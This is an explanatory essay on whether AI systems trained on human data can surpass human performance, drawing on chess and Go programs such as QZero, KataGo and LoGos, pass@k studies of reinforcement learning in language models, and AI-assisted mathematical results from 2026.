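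Extra computation may explain part of the 250 points. The two networks that predict winning chances run once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, while the network that copies moves runs once. In the same tournament, AlphaZero's value network, used in that way, rated 215 points higher than its policy network, and Leela's rated 126 points higher.

In another experiment, they gave Stockfish up to ten times as long for each evaluation, which makes it stronger, and trained the small network on the results. The network solved between 83% and 85% of the puzzles whatever the time limit. Stockfish was already so much stronger than the network that the network's own capacity was the limit. The large differences in strength come from replacing human choices with those of a superhuman program, and improving that program further may add little unless the network grows too.

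The source of the training positions also matters. When Ruoss and colleagues had the small network play Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, its rating against other programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. Stockfish had labelled only positions from normal games, so the shuffled openings were unlike any the network had trained on. Go networks trained on human games have the same difficulty, and self-play reduces it by producing positions that people never reached, along with the training targets for them.

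### Can self-play work without search?

In AlphaGo Zero, search gives the network a better target to train toward, and the self-play games provide results and new positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that uses no search in training or in play. It started from random play and learned without human games.

QZero has a single network that estimates Q(s, a), the value of playing move a in position s. After each move in its games against itself, training pulls that estimate towards

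r − Σ π(b|s′) [Q(s′, b) − α log π(b|s′)]

Here r is the reward if the move ends the game, and zero otherwise. The next position is s′, and π(b|s′) is the probability that the program, playing the other side, replies with b. That probability is larger for replies with a higher Q. α, which Liu and Wang set at 0.081, adds a small reward for keeping the choice of replies varied.

Apart from that reward and a different scale, this equation is close to the one for learning from the results of human games. Information about who won travels backwards from the end of the game, one move at a time. Unlike a program that learns from a fixed set of records, QZero can play the moves it overrates and correct its estimates.

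The method has trouble getting started, because a random network's estimates are useless as its own training targets. Liu and Wang's first three attempts failed, with the network giving every move the same value. They then began training with the actual results of games as targets, and the next three attempts worked.

QZero trained for five months on seven RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, a consumer model from 2018. One card ran the games and six trained the network. Liu and Wang then had it play people on an online platform, where it always chose the move with the highest Q. Its rank settled at 5 dan, on a scale that goes up to 9, and they estimate its Elo rating at 2,000 to 2,100. In their tests, it was still improving steadily when they stopped.

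The QZero paper describes QZero's strength as comparable to AlphaGo's and gives AlphaGo's rating without search as about 2,200. But Silver and colleagues reported 1,517 for AlphaGo's policy network alone, and their closest figure to 2,200 is 2,177, for a version that used both search and a value network. QZero may therefore be about 500 points stronger than AlphaGo's human-trained network, if the platform's ratings match AlphaGo's scale. The advantage looks smaller by rank, because later human-trained networks reached 4 or 5 dan on KGS without search, though ranks differ between servers.

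Self-play without search can take a network from random moves to about the level of the best networks that copied people. It has not yet clearly surpassed them, and it seems slow. QZero, trained this way, used about 1,050 GPU-days, roughly twice as many as KataGo's 19-day run, though on less powerful GPUs. KataGo became superhuman in that run, but it also had inputs designed for Go and used search when it played. Liu and Wang leave open whether learning or search makes better use of the same computing power. A fair test would give both kinds of training the same hardware, then compare the networks with search switched off.

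## Does the Go evidence carry over to language models?

Much like AlphaGo's first network, language models start by learning to predict what people did, in this case the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. The loss is also the same, so a perfect copy would repeat people's errors. But text contains much that game records lack, which should raise the limit on what a model can achieve by prediction alone. Most subjects also offer far less chance to practise than Go does, which should make it harder to get past that limit.

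### What text contains that game records lack

Go players can't take moves back, so a game record includes their blunders. A mathematician, by contrast, may spend a month on a proof and publish only the version that worked. Text is therefore often much better than anything its author could have written on the first attempt, and a model that learned to write such text on its first attempt would already outperform the author working at that speed. AlphaGo Zero's network benefited from a similar training target, since it learned to suggest immediately the moves that a search had found.

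Polished text also leaves out the author's failed ideas. A published proof shows only the steps that worked, so a model trained on such text gets little practice at noticing that an idea is bad and dropping it.

People write down many corrections of each other's work. A textbook explains why an older theory failed, and a reply on a programming forum points out the faulty line. A Go record shows a mistake and, perhaps a hundred moves later, a defeat, and the learner has to work out the connection. Text also includes measurements, whose closest equivalent in a Go record is the name of the winner. Measurements record how the world behaved, whatever the author believed, so a model might find a pattern in them that no author noticed.

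Writers also specialise. In the transcendence experiments, a model trained to imitate its sources could outperform all of them without a lower sampling temperature only if the sources that knew more about a topic also wrote more about it. Text meets this condition far better than Go does. Cardiologists write most of the technical literature on the heart, but Go players have to play endgames whether or not they are good at them.

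Go has the advantage once a model goes beyond prediction, because a program can try anything and find out exactly whether it worked:

| Subject | What decides whether an attempt succeeded | Cost of another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules | Seconds of computing |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Seconds to hours of computing |
| Programming | Tests, which can miss faults | Seconds to hours of computing |
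| Medicine | What happens to patients | Months or years, and some risk |
| Essays | Readers, who disagree | A reader's time |

### The argument that models must learn from experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't, by itself, reach superhuman intelligence in many important subjects. Their reasons are that developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that new theorems and scientific discoveries lie outside what people have written.

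Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more using the checker. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

Silver and Sutton also see a limit in the common practice of training a model to earn high ratings from people for its answers, because the model can't discover a better strategy if the raters don't appreciate it. In Go, a panel of professionals in 2013 would have rated an early 3-3 invasion poorly, and a program trained on their ratings would have learned to avoid it. Silver and Sutton would instead reward measurable results, such as exam scores for a program that teaches or a patient's resting heart rate for one that gives health advice.

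Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago would have explained physics in Newton's terms, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago in religious terms. People got past each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

The Go evidence fits this argument well, since the programs known to be superhuman all learned from self-play. But a discovery doesn't always need new observations. Astronomers had recorded the anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it, so text from 1910 already contained an important piece of the evidence for general relativity. Nobody knows whether a model trained only to predict that text would have found the explanation. Silver and Sutton also concede that the game-playing programs never moved beyond closed problems with a single clear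 reward, while language models became general by learning from human data.

### The argument against a low ceiling

The generality of language models is the best reason to expect more from them than from a Go network. Silver and Sutton themselves note that one model can solve physics problems, summarise legal documents and help with a medical diagnosis. No person has read the main literature of all these fields, so a model could be weaker than the best specialist in each and still be the first to connect a method in one with a problem in another. Different Go players' knowledge overlaps heavily, so a Go network has much less to combine.

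Language models can also write out intermediate steps and build on them, so even without new data, they aren't limited to a single pass through the network, as Go policy networks are when choosing a move.

Language models predict the next word of a text, the task they are first trained on, more accurately than people can. Yudkowsky's argument implies that they have room to keep improving, because the task has no ceiling at the human level. But Go networks can predict moves as well as a strong amateur and still play worse than one, so better prediction does not necessarily mean better answers. Sutskever suggests asking a model how a wiser person would answer, which is one way to bring out more of what it has learned, though developers mostly use further training.

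### What does reinforcement learning add?

After learning to predict text, models that reason about mathematics or programming usually go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new abilities or mainly draws out abilities the model already has. If it only draws out existing abilities, then prediction has taught the model more than its ordinary answers show, as Nesov expects of a Go model, but reinforcement learning can't take the model beyond what it learned from prediction.

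Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves one 10% of the time and the other 2%. Afterwards, it solves the easier one 80% of the time and never solves the harder one.

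| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before | pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far more reliable, but the original, or base model, can solve more problems if it gets enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several families of models and in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The team concluded that reinforcement learning made good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of it. Training a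 model on a stronger model's answers did extend what it could solve, much as the chess network that learned from Stockfish benefited from a better teacher.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in one school set, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained a sound derivation. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

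A later paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), traced most of the improvement to a small share of tokens. A base model with 4 billion parameters solved 10.0% of AIME problems per attempt, and its trained version solved 19.3%. The experiment let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. That alone raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

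The base model evidently needed help with only a few decisions, but greater consistency could not have provided that help. Zhang, Lu and colleagues sharpened the model's probabilities over whole answers, which has much the same purpose as lowering the temperature, and it did no better on AIME than when it took its most probable token each time. So the majority-vote effect that let ChessFormer 1000 beat its teachers doesn't explain what reinforcement learning added here.

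The best evidence for new abilities comes from puzzles that no model could have read about. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming language. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because it compares a model's better attempts with its worse ones, and these were all equally bad. The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then it improved suddenly and eventually solved nearly all of them. It did less well on new problems that required a quite different approach from those in training.

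Evidence from models that use tools is weaker. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with a search tool on 100 questions that each took two searches, the second depending on what the first had found. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained version gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in five. A third version, trained to copy expert solutions to the same 200 practice questions, solved only 73. The difference between reinforcement learning and copying is more convincing, because the reinforcement learning version solved nine questions that the copying version missed, while the copying version solved only one that the other missed.

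These results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how hard the practice problems are. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 percentage points. The models also needed some earlier exposure to the kind of story in which the problems were set. They could learn to solve hard problems set in a certain kind of story when 1% of their original training data used it, but 0.1% was too little.

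The starting point also mattered in other studies. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a base model caught up with its trained version on AIME but not on logic puzzles that it had probably seen less often. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. A model that knew the separate skills but had never seen them combined did not improve at all.

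Self-play in Go avoids much of this difficulty. One side wins every game, so there is always a success to compare with a failure, and the opponent improves along with the program. A language model working through a fixed list of problems may not produce both successes and failures, so someone has to keep finding problems just within its reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) does this by having a teacher help with a small number of problems the model always fails. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

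### LoGos, a language model that learned Go

LoGos superficially resembles the experiment Gietelink Oldenziel had in mind. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* describes how the LoGos developers taught Go to two general language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They collected more than five million games by professionals and top amateurs and took ten million positions from those games.

But LoGos learned from KataGo's analysis of those positions, not by predicting the players' moves. The developers turned KataGo's top-ranked moves, predicted continuations and estimated chances of winning into short written analyses. The model trained on these, on 100,000 human comments about games, and on worked solutions in mathematics and programming. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it reasoned in words before choosing a move and received more reward the higher KataGo ranked that move. Because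 LoGos learned mainly from KataGo in both stages, its results can't show what a model can learn from human games alone.

LoGos's developers describe it as comparable to human professionals. Their main evidence is a test of 1,000 positions that counts a move as correct if it is among KataGo's candidates. The larger LoGos model scored 88.6%, and KataGo's human model set to 9 dan scored 87.8%, a difference of eight positions that could easily be due to chance. The test is also forgiving, since the human model still scored 67.4% when set to 18 kyu, which is close to beginner level. And without search, the 9-dan setting falls short of top players. The scores therefore show that LoGos chooses moves about as well as a strong amateur, but not whether it plays at a professional level.

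LoGos showed another weakness when it played whole games. It originally received each game as a list of moves, and its choices got worse as the list grew. In one game against a program of roughly mid-level professional strength, it was well ahead for 160 moves and then lost its lead within the next 40. At one point it answered the opponent's last stone when a move elsewhere was much more valuable. Giving the model the current board as a grid of numbers largely prevented the decline in accuracy.

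LoGos fits the findings about starting points. It scored between 60% and 70% after the first stage, and reinforcement learning raised that to 88%. When the developers skipped the first stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to general models, none of them reached even the 18-kyu score. Human games might also provide a starting point, but nobody seems to have tried this, and the developers say their method needs a large supply of expert knowledge of the kind KataGo provides.

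### Why tree search suits Go better than language

The usual reinforcement learning for language models resembles AlphaGo's one day of self-play without search. It rewards every token in a successful answer, even the useless ones, and an answer can run to more than 100,000 tokens. If a search like AlphaGo Zero's worked for language, it might bring the same kind of improvement as in Go.

Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that search is simple in Go because a player has a limited number of moves to choose from and a value network can estimate who is winning before the game ends. But reasoning in language can continue in countless ways, and an unfinished argument is hard to score before it's clear whether it solves the problem.

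The formula that guides the search in Go works poorly for language because it relies on counts and averages that build up as the program returns to the same moves. A language model that proposes whole steps of reasoning almost never proposes the same one twice, so each count stays at zero or one and there is no average to improve. If the search chooses among single tokens instead, the options do repeat, but one token gives little indication of whether the argument will work. Jang suspects that this kind of search would favour steps that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem.

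Jang expects people to return in some form to tree-shaped reasoning, which Google researchers tried in 2023 or 2024. He considers mathematics more promising than, say, a business negotiation, because its logical structure makes it easier to back up and compare paths. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, pointed out that language models already do something similar within a single answer when they try an approach, find that it fails and go back. Jang agreed that this looks like human reasoning, and it needs no explicit tree.

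### What do the mathematical results show?

By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem by an internal version of its model Claude. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space must map some smaller closed part of that space into itself, apart from the part that contains only zero. An operator here is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another while respecting addition and scaling. Claude constructed an operator that has no such part. According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction joins larger and larger finite spaces and makes small adjustments so that the operators on them approach a limit. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the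 invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate proof checkers accepted the formal version.

In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in more than two dimensions, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. The conjecture is that a certain kind of polynomial function can always be reversed. The counterexample is a formula short enough to fit in a social media post.

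Andrew Blumberg, another mathematician, was unimpressed by that result as evidence about AI. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, he describes it as exactly the kind of thing he would expect a machine to do, because there are many polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people can. His point is fair for a short formula, but it applies much less to the invariant subspace problem, where the solution had to rule out infinitely many subspaces by argument.

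Anthropic does not seem to have published how it trained the model that solved the invariant subspace problem. The published accounts of similar systems all describe training that involved more than prediction. AlphaProof generated nearly all of the proofs it trained on, and Yue and colleagues identify reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main driver of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. If Anthropic's model learned in a similar way, its result is the same kind of evidence as AlphaGo Master's 60 wins. It would show that a system that starts from human data can go beyond what people have achieved, but not that prediction alone would have been enough.

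The results also can't show whether reinforcement learning created the ability or drew it out. Suppose a proof depends on 40 decisions, and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. It would find the whole proof about once in a trillion attempts, too rarely for any practical pass@k test to detect. If training raised the chance of each correct decision to 95%, the model would succeed about one time in eight. Training could then be said to have drawn out the ability, because the base model already made each correct choice half the time, or to have created it, because the base model would almost never have produced the whole proof.
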